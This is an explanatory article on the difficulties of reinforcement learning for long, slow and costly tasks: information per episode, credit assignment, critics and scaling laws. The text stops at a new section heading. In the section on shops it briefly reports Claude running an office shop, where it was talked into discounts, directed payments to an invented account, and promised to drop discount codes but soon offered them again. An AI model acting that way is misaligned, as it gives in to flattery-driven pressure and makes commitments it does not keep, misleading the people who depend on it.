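# Reinforcement learning on slow, costly and long-horizon real-world tasks

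## What makes a task slow, costly or long for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. An *agent* acts in an *environment*, which may be a video game, a cooling plant or a computer with an unfinished program on it. Each action changes the environment and may produce a *reward*, a number that measures how well the task is going. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that the actions that preceded high rewards become more likely.

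The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action, here usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. In the standard notation, which Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, also use, the agent is in state $s_t$ at step $t$, draws an action $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)$ and collects a reward $r_t$. One complete attempt at a task, from the start to the final reward, is an *episode* or *rollout*. The number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, $H$, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*:

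$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H$$

A language-model agent is a language model that runs tools through surrounding software, called its *harness*. Such an agent often gets zero reward at every step until it stops, when a test suite or grader gives the whole attempt a single score, the *outcome reward*.

Training is a loop. The current policy attempts some tasks, a scorer grades the episodes, the algorithm changes $\theta$ a little, and the changed policy goes back to the tasks. Each pass is an *update*. What remains to settle is how a score becomes a change in $\theta$, and for language models a widely used answer comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Earlier practice trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and judged each attempt against the prediction. DeepSeekMath dropped the second network and compared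 attempts with one another. The policy tries the same task $G$ times, the attempts earn $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and attempt $i$ gets a *group-relative advantage* of

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the $G$ rewards and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation.

The update then moves the parameters in roughly this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \cdot \frac{1}{H_i}\sum_{t=1}^{H_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

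In words: make every action in the better-than-average attempts more likely, and every action in the worse-than-average ones less likely. (The full method also limits how far one update can push the policy, and penalises drift from a reference model. In the formula each token of text counts as an action. When people speak of an agent's decisions they usually mean something coarser, one call to the model.)

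Suppose sixteen copies of an agent try to write the same program, and four succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A good decision in a failed attempt also gets −0.58, because, as *FIPO* (2026) points out, the method gives every step the same credit whatever it contributed. If all sixteen attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the computation spent on them. *RePO* (2025) names this as a weakness on tasks that are far too hard or far too easy.

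### Three tasks, four difficulties

Nothing in the formulas mentions time or money. To see where those come in, it helps to have some concrete tasks.

One slow task is building a software repository. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen language models to write whole repositories from plain-language specifications. Each attempt by a 122-billion-parameter model took 1.93 hours on average. Such attempts involve hundreds of exchanges between the model and its environment and about a million tokens of text.

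The other two examples are invented but fairly ordinary. In one, an agent runs a small shop for a month. It orders stock, sets prices and writes to suppliers, and its score is the profit at the end. In the other, an agent plans a laboratory experiment. It picks a few conditions, a technician or a robot prepares the samples, and the cultures grow for three days. One measurement then gives the score.

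All three are "long" in everyday speech, but they are hard for different reasons.

The repository and shop tasks involve hundreds of decisions but give only one score at the end. An early decision, such as how to divide the program into modules, may cause problems only much later. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that spreading one score over more decisions changes more actions at once without showing which ones mattered. It adds that doubling the number of decisions does not necessarily double the noise in the update, which also depends on the policy and the comparison baseline. The laboratory agent hardly has this problem because it makes perhaps a dozen choices.

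A laboratory agent can wait a long time for results because faster chips don't make cultures grow faster. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester list real systems in which a single time step lasts from an hour to several months, and others, such as online advertising and drug therapy, in which rewards arrive months after the action. Software tasks can also be slow, though less so. *KLong* (February 2026), a paper on training agents for very long tasks, put a full attempt at more than 12 hours and called reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible. Its training cut attempts off at a time limit and raised the limit in stages. "Infeasible" is probably too strong as a general claim, since Wang and colleagues were training on multi-hour attempts by September, though they had a great many processors.

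Attempts also differ in expense. A repository attempt uses computing time, a month of bad pricing loses the shop revenue, and a laboratory attempt uses reagents and staff time. Exploratory actions have no real-world consequences in a simulator, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues stress that they do on a real system, where the agent has to perform acceptably while it is learning. They add that there is often only one instance of the system, which rules out the usual remedy of running hundreds of copies in parallel.

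Tasks also differ in whether the environment can be reset to its starting state. The repository is easy to reset by deleting the container and starting another from the same image. The laboratory can prepare fresh samples from the same stock, which will be similar but never identical. The shop can't repeat a month, because customers have gone elsewhere and suppliers remember who paid late. The lack of an exact reset undermines the group-relative formula, because $\hat{A}_i$ compares several attempts at the *same* task. Sixteen shops in different streets would provide sixteen scores, but much of the difference between them would come from the streets.

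Robotics researchers ran into the reset problem early. *Leave no Trace* (2017) argues that a bad policy can put a robot into a state from which it can't learn any further, and that waiting for a person to reset the robot often limits learning more than the speed of data collection does. Its solution was to train a second policy to undo what the first one did. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared learning with and without resets. With resets, a robot earned high reward in training from either camera images or a compact numerical description of the scene. Without them, it earned high reward in training only with the compact description, and even those policies did very poorly when tested afterwards.

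### Horizon, duration and human time

Horizon is the number of decisions in an episode, and *episode duration* is the clock time the episode takes. The laboratory experiment has a short horizon and a long duration, while an Atari game can have thousands of decisions in a few minutes of play.

Clock time is also an unreliable measure for language-model agents. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) notes that it combines model speed, the running time of whatever scores the work, and system overhead, and that several agents working in parallel can do far more computation in the same number of hours. The paper counts cumulative tokens instead. This makes sense for comparing agents, but it doesn't capture the wait in the shop example, where the month takes just as long however few tokens the agent uses.

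Both get confused with the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes for each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which the model succeeds half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. A repository that takes an agent two hours could well be more than a day's work for a programmer. METR also excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This matters for training too, because a trainer can score each problem separately and avoid long episodes.

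METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These measurements of model capability do not directly measure how long a training episode lasts.

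### The time budget

How long does training take? To a first approximation,

$$T \approx U \times W$$

where $U$ is the number of updates that have to happen one after another and $W$ is the wait for each batch of episodes. The product is unforgiving because of the words "one after another". Update 2 needs episodes from the policy that update 1 produced, and those episodes cannot begin until that policy exists.

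Fifty updates is a modest run. Wang and colleagues made 48 with their largest model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its score on a repository-building benchmark rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. Each of their updates used 32 tasks with 16 attempts apiece, or 512 episodes. Applying the same figures to all three examples gives:

| Task | Wait per batch | 50 updates in sequence | Combined length of all 25,600 episodes |
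|---|---|---|---|
| Software repository | 2 hours | 100 hours (about 4 days) | about 6 years |
| Laboratory experiment | 3 days | 150 days (about 5 months) | about 210 years |
| Shop | 1 month | 50 months (over 4 years) | about 2,100 years |

Parallel copies deal with the last column, because with 512 containers, laboratory benches or shops, all the episodes for an update run at once. Nobody has 512 shops available for a half-trained agent, and at $1,000 an experiment the laboratory work would cost $25.6 million. Even with unlimited money, the third column would not change, because the first result from a one-month episode still arrives after one month. More copies make each update less noisy, which may reduce the number of updates needed, but they don't reduce $W$.

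Batching attempts can lengthen the wait for an update, since a batch is complete only when its slowest attempt finishes. In the 122-billion-parameter run, the average attempt took 1.93 hours, but the slowest in each group of 16 took 2.96 hours on average, and about one group in ten took four hours or more. If those delays are independent, a batch of 32 groups has a 96% chance of including at least one group that takes that long. Always waiting for every attempt to finish would therefore stretch the fifty updates to about 200 hours, twice the figure in the table.

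In practice, the run with the larger model took 75.42 hours for its 48 updates, or under 1.6 hours each, even though most of its groups took at least four hours to finish. The scheduler achieved this by overlapping training with unfinished episodes and by letting some updates use data from a slightly outdated policy. So $U$ in the formula should count only the updates that must wait for fresh data. The central engineering question in training on hours-long episodes is how far that number can safely fall. The shop would need a much larger reduction, because fifty updates would take about a year even if only one in four had to wait.

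The same arithmetic applies to long runs that agents can already complete. Nijkamp (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, reports a ten-day run in which an agent reproduced a published reinforcement-learning result while a person checked on it once a day. The agent improved by writing notes to itself, without any change to the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, those ten days are a single episode, so fifty sequential updates, each using new episodes of that length, would take 500 days.

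Much of reinforcement learning's reputation rests on games and mathematics, which avoid these problems. The method has always needed a lot of experience. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, calculated that the best Atari system of the day needed 18 million frames, about 83 hours of play, to match people at games that most of them pick up in minutes. That was tolerable because a game is software, so it resets instantly, losing does no harm, and copies are nearly free. Irpan warned that most real-world settings lack these advantages. Mathematics has them too. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers to each question, none longer than 1,024 tokens, so each batch finished quickly, and wrong answers harmed nobody. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's results, reinforcement learning drove current systems' gains in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check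 the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

Methods for handling these tasks reduce different parts of the time and expense of training. Better scheduling keeps processors busy during hours-long episodes and reduces the number of separate waits. Time limits, subgoals and larger actions shorten the episode or leave fewer decisions between an action and its score. A simulated workplace, such as a shop, replaces a month of real operation with the time the simulation takes to run, and it can be reset. Training on recorded decisions removes the wait for episodes to finish, but someone must then estimate from the same records whether the new policy is fit to run. When the outcome comes late, such as whether customers still subscribe next year, an early measurement can stand in for it. An agent can also copy recordings of people at work before it attempts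 the task. Finally, a trainer can use only short tasks and rely on the ability carrying over to long ones.

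## How much information one episode gives

When the only reward is a pass or a fail at the end of an episode, that reward can give the policy at most one bit of information. The wait for each episode matters more when the policy learns so little from it.

The theory measures information by surprise. An outcome that had probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits when it happens, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and a success that had a 1% chance carries 6.6 bits. Unfortunately the other 99 attempts in a hundred fail, as everybody expected, and each of those failures carries about 0.014 bits. Weighting the two outcomes by how often they occur gives the average information in a pass/fail reward, its *entropy*:

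$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the *pass rate*, the policy's chance of succeeding at the task.

| Pass rate | Bits in one success | Average bits per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 | 99.98% |

The group-relative method learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. At a 1% pass rate, this happens in about 85 of every 100 groups of sixteen. Even at a 25% pass rate, the sixteen programming attempts in the earlier example carry at most 13 bits of information in total.

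### One bit per million tokens

A language model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it, with feedback on every prediction. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compared this with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

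Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most that a prediction can teach. A model that already knows how common each token is has about 11 bits left to learn, and one that can also use the context has only a few. Ord settles on about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a check, he takes GPT-4 to have about $10^{12}$ parameters, or $3\times10^{13}$ bits of storage, and $10^{13}$ tokens of training text, which also comes to 3 bits per token. (The match surprised him a bit. It would require the model to store everything it was taught, so it's probably partly luck.)

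For reinforcement learning, Ord starts with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. Each attempt is graded only as a pass or fail at the end, so it gives less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. For long agent tasks, Ord looks at METR's tests of OpenAI's o3 model, which allowed 16 million tokens per task. He guesses that an attempt at the limit of the model's ability would produce about a million tokens, which means less than 1 bit per million tokens. His guess is reasonable, since the repository-building attempts by Wang and colleagues also came to about a million tokens each.

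Those figures assume a pass rate near 50%, where a pass/fail reward gives the most information. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that it gives much less at lower pass rates. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 100,000, showing it the answer provides 16.6 bits, while letting it guess and marking the guess provides 0.0002 bits on average. Reinforcement learning from scratch would spend most of its time at such low pass rates. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) mostly argues against the pessimists, but agrees that earlier training must first raise the pass rate to a useful level.

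Steve Newman wrote in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* that training yields roughly one bit per attempted task, which is fine while tasks take minutes. But when a task takes a month, he wrote, "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." He considered splitting the project into subtasks and scoring each separately, but thought this would lose something important. Finishing one part of a large project helps a programmer understand the rest a little better, but an agent that forgets everything after each part doesn't gain that understanding.

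### What a few bits can do

The arithmetic is sound, but as Ord himself points out, it gives only an upper limit on how much a model could learn from a reward, not how much it does learn. He adds that graded rewards could provide more than one bit, and that knowing whether a task succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. He concedes that the argument may therefore be much weaker than it first seems. He still expects a millionfold gap to have practical effects, and his best guess is that it makes models' gains narrower, so that they improve a lot at what their developers train them on but pick up fewer unplanned abilities.

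Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) had already considered the value of particular bits in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*. They contrast reinforcement learning with telecommunications, where the aim is to move as many bits per second as possible. In reinforcement learning, bits are only a means to reward, so a designer has to consider how hard each piece of information is to get and how useful it is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* applies much the same idea to language models. In pretraining, the bits go toward predicting every word, and most words have little to do with whether a task succeeds, whereas a success signal is only about that. As evidence, the essay says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it supplies far more information by the naive count. The essay presents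 this as common experience, without measurements.

If rewards carry so little information, a very small change to the model should hold all of it. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested this with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. The rewards carried at most one bit per attempt, or about 320,000 bits in total. Training the smallest add-on, which had 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole network. By the same count, the 5.3 million episodes that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph.

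In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters (26 bytes) in a Qwen model with over 7 billion. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

Much of the gain on GSM8K may come from prompting or answer format, because in another of the paper's comparisons the same model scores 88% before this training. The harder tests are better evidence. Training 13 parameters raised the average across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

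26 bytes is too little to hold much new mathematics, so the training must mostly have made the model use abilities it already had. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked for this directly. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Most of the trained model's answers followed a strategy that the untrained model had also used on that question, but 12.7% did not.

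That 12.7% is an upper limit on new strategies, and probably a loose one, because a strategy that the untrained model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. Reweighting can still matter a great deal. On BoxNet, a planning task where the untrained model rarely succeeded, Cheng and colleagues found that training raised the success rate on a single try from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. On mathematics, training usually raised success on a single try but reduced the number of problems solved in 1,024 tries.

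So a few bits can be enough to improve a model that can already do the task some of the time. With pass/fail scoring, all the episodes in Wang and colleagues' largest repository-building run would have provided at most 24,576 bits, or 3 kilobytes, and the model's score rose by six points. When a task needs a lot of knowledge the model lacks, developers add more pretraining-style data before reinforcement learning.

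### More than pass or fail

The one-bit limit comes from the scoring. In *sft v rl* (2025), a collection of arguments about the subject, the researcher Susan Zhang notes that rewards for intermediate steps or single tokens would let the information grow with the length of the episode. Rishabh Agarwal replies that one bit confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the model more than one confirming a one-in-ten solution. That's true, and the group-relative formula has a mild form of this effect, giving a lone success among sixteen attempts an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1.73 for each success when four succeed. But this doesn't raise the average information per episode above the limit, because the failed episodes count too.

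A score with ten equally likely grades, which partial credit for unfinished work can provide, carries 3.3 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Feedback in words can carry more information than a score. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of an agent guessing how a biased coin will land. The reply "miss" carries one bit at most, but adding that the guess was too optimistic and the coin seems to favour tails rules out many more hypotheses. This helps only if the algorithm can use the words, and a method that reduces each attempt to one number can't.

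### Ten thousand times more training

Ord has separately used test scores to estimate the gain from extra reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, from November 2025, he compares it with the gain from extra *inference*, the computation a finished model uses when it works on a problem, which increases when the model thinks for longer. He concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

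He got this from a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME, and both have a logarithmic horizontal axis covering a factor of about 100. Over that range, extra inference raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra training raises it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so the same climb needs twice as many factors of ten: four where inference needs two. (Taken literally, 33 points per hundredfold would put the figure nearer 4,000 than 10,000, which gives an idea of the precision here.)

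A later chart covering o1 and o3 fits the estimate better: accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% across a 10,000-fold range. Ord also found that o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's scores using about a third of the tokens.

Ord worries about the cost of scaling up reinforcement learning. It began as a tiny share of total training, so multiplying it by ten added almost nothing to the total cost. Once it equals pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he allowed for perhaps two more tenfold increases and expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027, so the main test of his forecast is still to come.

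Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, accepts much of this in its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that extra inference is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. But it considers the data thin, because they are a few points read off one company's charts, and outsiders can't see the details.

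Epoch AI also expects that better algorithms have made the training line steeper since o1 and o3. Its evidence comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, for which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 processor-hours comparing training recipes. Epoch AI reads their curves as showing that the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as the standard group-relative method, though at far smaller scales than OpenAI's. One change, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 52% to 61%. However, the fitted curves flatten out, so for a given model and set of problems, more training eventually stops raising the pass rate even with the best recipe.

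Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Falling costs answer Ord's worry about users' bills fairly well. They would also make software episodes cheaper to run, but an episode that involves running a shop for a month would still take a month. Since Ord's training curves come from competition mathematics, neither side has measured the returns on tasks where one attempt takes weeks.

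### A hundred shops for a year

Suppose a hundred copies of the shop agent each run a shop for a year, and each shop is marked every month as making a profit or a loss. If each month is an episode, the 1,200 episodes give at most 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. At Ord's 3 bits per token, that is as much information as 400 tokens of ordinary text. If only one month in ten is profitable, the maximum drops to about 560 bits.

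Dividing profit into ten equally likely bands would raise the information to about 4,000 bits, but some of those bits would reflect the weather or nearby roadworks.

Morris and colleagues trained only 26 bytes of parameters, well under the 150 bytes. But finding the right values took 90,000 attempts, because they made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each problem per pass. The hundred shops would need 75 years to make that many attempts.

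Running a shop for a month produces far more than one bit of information. Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* recounts how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude set prices without checking costs, sent some customers to a payment account that it had made up, and let people talk it into discounts. Recording only a "loss" at the end of the month would not have distinguished these mistakes. An employee singled out the discounts by asking why Claude offered 25% off to staff when 99% of its customers were staff. Claude agreed that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

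## Tracing a late reward back to the decisions behind it

If Claude's month running the office shop had been a training episode, and a worse one than average, the group-relative method would have made every decision in it less likely, the sensible stock orders as well as the discount codes. The method separates good decisions from bad ones by averaging over many episodes. A good decision appears a little more often in successful episodes than in failed ones, so over enough episodes the increases in its probability outweigh the decreases. Researchers call the problem of working out which decisions caused a reward *credit assignment*. Solving it by averaging takes many episodes, which is a problem when each one is slow.

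### How many episodes one decision takes

Suppose a repository agent picks each of two designs half the time. Design A leads to success in 55% of attempts and design B in 50%. The average reward is 0.525, so choosing A is worth 0.025 more than average. Each reward is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the effect is a twentieth of the noise in a single episode.

With $n$ episodes per design, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

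$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45+0.50\times0.50}{n}}\approx\frac{0.705}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A common standard for detecting a difference is two standard errors. Setting $0.05 = 2\,\text{SE}$ gives $n \approx 800$. Detecting a difference of one percentage point, which is five times smaller, takes 25 times as many episodes.

| Success rates | Episodes per option | Episodes in total | Week-long episodes, 100 copies |
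|---|---|---|---|
| 55% against 50% | 800 | 1,600 | 16 weeks |
| 51% against 50% | 20,000 | 40,000 | 400 weeks (nearly 8 years) |

Even these numbers are slightly optimistic, because a real difference of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes twice as many episodes.

However, training doesn't require proof that a decision helped or hurt. Each update is a small step in a direction that is right somewhat more often than wrong, and the errors partly cancel. The same 1,600 episodes can also provide evidence about every decision at once, as long as the agent varies the decisions independently. But among 300 decisions that make no difference, about 14 would pass the two-standard-error test by luck.

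Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the noise grows with the number of decisions. If single actions correlate only weakly with the return, the variance of the estimated update is roughly

$$\text{Var}[R]\cdot\text{Var}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The terms in the sum are uncorrelated, so their variances add up and the total grows nearly in proportion to $H$. Ten times as many decisions then need about ten times as many episodes for the same precision. The growth is slower if the extra decisions are ones that the policy makes the same way almost every time, because those contribute very little to the sum. (Dividing by the length of the episode, as the group-relative formula does, shrinks the signal along with the noise.)

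Salimans and colleagues proposed changing the network's parameters at random once per episode and scoring the whole altered policy, so the variance doesn't depend on $H$. On most Atari games, this matched a standard method's final performance but used 3 to 10 times as much data, which makes it a poor choice when each episode takes a week.

### Discounting

One standard way to reduce the noise is to give an action less credit for rewards that come long after it. The *discounted return* from step $t$ is

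$$G_t = r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps later counts for 37% of its value, and one 300 steps later for 5%. Most of the variation in distant rewards comes from other decisions, so leaving them out removes a lot of noise. Salimans and colleagues call this critical to the success on Atari games, but warn that it biases the update when actions have long-lasting effects.

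In the shop example, if the agent makes 300 decisions in a month, $100 of profit at the end of the month counts for less than $5 at the first decision, so training would favour clearing the stock for $10 today. More data can't fix this bias, because the algorithm is maximising discounted profit instead of total profit. Discounting also helps little on a task whose only reward comes at the end, since it shrinks an early decision's signal and noise by the same factor.

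### Predicting the outcome along the way

The other standard remedy is a *value function*, $V(s)$, which estimates how much reward the policy will collect from state $s$ onwards. It is usually a second neural network like the one that DeepSeekMath dropped, and researchers call it a *critic*. After each action, the algorithm compares the new prediction, plus any reward just received, with the old one:

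$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

This *temporal-difference error* corrects the critic through the update $V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\eta\,\delta_t$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. It also estimates how much better or worse the action was than the policy's usual choice.

Suppose the critic estimates the chance of finishing the repository at 40% before the agent picks a design and at 30% afterwards. With $\gamma = 1$, the choice of design gets a credit of −0.10. If the attempt then fails, the errors over the whole episode add up to −0.40, the final reward minus the first prediction. The critic's predictions determine how that total is divided among the decisions, and a good decision made after the bad one can still get positive credit.

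*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) explains why temporal-difference learning can need much less data, using the example of a company that compares 100 designs for a web page. Say each page gets 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click through to the checkout, and 4% of those buy. Each page then makes about two sales, and an estimate from two sales has a random error of about 70%. Temporal-difference learning instead estimates each page's click rate, with an error of about 14%, and multiplies it by the purchase rate at the checkout. It can estimate the purchase rate from all 5,000 people who clicked, whichever page they saw, with an error of about 7%. The combined error is about 15%. When the company compares two pages, the 7% error cancels because both estimates use the same purchase rate.

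In a 120-step simulation, Cheikhi and Russo found that temporal differences made the squared error about 5 times smaller for the value of a starting state, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference in value between two starting states. As the horizon lengthened, the error in that difference grew proportionally with direct averaging but stayed flat with temporal differences.

The saving depends on visitors at the checkout page being equally likely to buy, whichever design brought them there. If one design wins clicks with a misleading promise, its visitors will buy less often, and the pooled figure will make that design look better than it is. Recording which design each visitor came from would remove this bias, but it would also remove the pooling and reduce the method to direct averaging. The same trade-off is harder to manage for language-model agents, because their state is usually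 the whole transcript so far, and the transcripts of two attempts usually soon differ. A critic can pool their data only by giving similar predictions to similar transcripts, which helps if the transcripts are similar in ways that affect the reward.

A late reward also takes time to affect the early predictions. If every prediction starts at zero, the first success corrects only the prediction for the last state, the next success corrects the one before it, and so on. In the simplest version of the method, it would take 300 successful episodes through the same states for a success to affect predictions 300 steps back. *RUDDER* (2018) describes the result as a large bias that persists for a long time.

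*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced a widely used compromise, which adds up the errors that follow an action with fading weights:

$$\hat{A}_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the critic's next prediction, so it has little noise but is biased by the critic's errors. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 removes that bias but adds all the noise from later steps.

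Developers of language models have alternated between using critics and leaving them out. According to *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), value estimates are badly biased when episodes are long and rewards are rare, which is a reason to leave critics out. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding agent, describes a return to critics because comparing whole attempts gave coarse credit and noisy updates. During training, its critic can use information that the policy doesn't have, such as test results. The method can also penalise one bad tool call without penalising the whole attempt.

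*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared training with a critic to the group-relative method. The critic generally did better with small batches, while the group-relative method often matched or beat it with large ones. The best choice depends on how many resources an attempt takes compared with an update. This should favour critics on slow tasks, but that is an extrapolation, because the language-model experiments did not isolate the effect of the horizon.

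A trainer can assign credit more directly when the environment can return to an earlier state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* shows that restoring the exact state before a decision, trying each option and comparing the average results gives an unbiased estimate of the decision's effect. A trainer can do this with a saved copy of a repository's container, but not with a shop, which can't be returned to an earlier state. Even with a container, each trial still has to run to the end.

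### A straight line in the horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how much extra data imperfect credit assignment requires. They deliberately used a very simple task. At each step, the agent sees a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image dataset, and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Its answer doesn't affect which digit comes next.

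Credit assignment is easy here, so they made it artificially hard. They set $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma = 1-\frac{2}{h+1}$, which credits each action with the rewards from about $h$ steps, its own included. They varied this "horizon length" $h$ from 1 to 256. The covariance matrix of the policy gradient, which describes the noise in an update, is then approximately

$$\Sigma_\theta+\Pi_\theta\left(h+\frac{1}{h}-2\right)$$

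$\Sigma_\theta$ is the noise from the task itself, and the second term is the noise from crediting actions with rewards they didn't cause. The expression in $h$ comes from a short sum. Later rewards enter with weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$, and the variances of independent rewards add up with the squares of those weights:

$$\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots=\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}=\frac{(h-1)^2}{4h}=\frac{1}{4}\left(h+\frac{1}{h}-2\right)$$

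The bracket is 0 at $h=1$, about 14 at $h=16$ and 254 at $h=256$, so it soon grows almost linearly with $h$. A batch $c$ times as large offsets $c$ times the variance, so the number of steps needed should have the form $a+bh$, where $a$ doesn't depend on the horizon.

Hilton and colleagues checked this by counting the steps needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts closely followed a straight line, though less so for short horizons and large networks. At very short horizons, the number of steps fell as $h$ rose, and they suspect poorly chosen training settings caused this.

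The result depends on the assumption that steps are independent. In a shop, today's order changes what is on the shelves tomorrow, and an agent that never tries a better supplier gets no data about it. Naming digits requires no such exploration. The rewards in the experiment also arrived immediately, and only the algorithm's settings made it unclear which action had earned them.

Another part of the paper deals with expensive environments. Training a model with $N$ parameters for $E$ steps takes computation proportional to $NE$. If running the environment for one step costs as much as running a model with $N_e$ parameters, the total becomes proportional to

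$$(N+N_e)\,E$$

Hilton and colleagues use this and their fitted curves to confirm the rule of thumb that it is usually inefficient to train a model that is much cheaper to run than its environment. Larger models need fewer steps, and when $N$ is far below $N_e$, enlarging the model adds little to the cost of each step. If the laboratory agent makes a dozen choices in a $1,000 experiment, and each choice costs ten cents in computing, doubling the model's running cost would add about 0.1% to the bill.

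Making the network larger can reduce the number of steps needed only so far, though. On the video game StarPilot, even an infinitely wide network would, by one estimate, need about half as many steps as the largest one trained. These networks were also trained from scratch, so the rule may not fully apply to language models that start with a lot of knowledge.

### Counting episodes instead of steps

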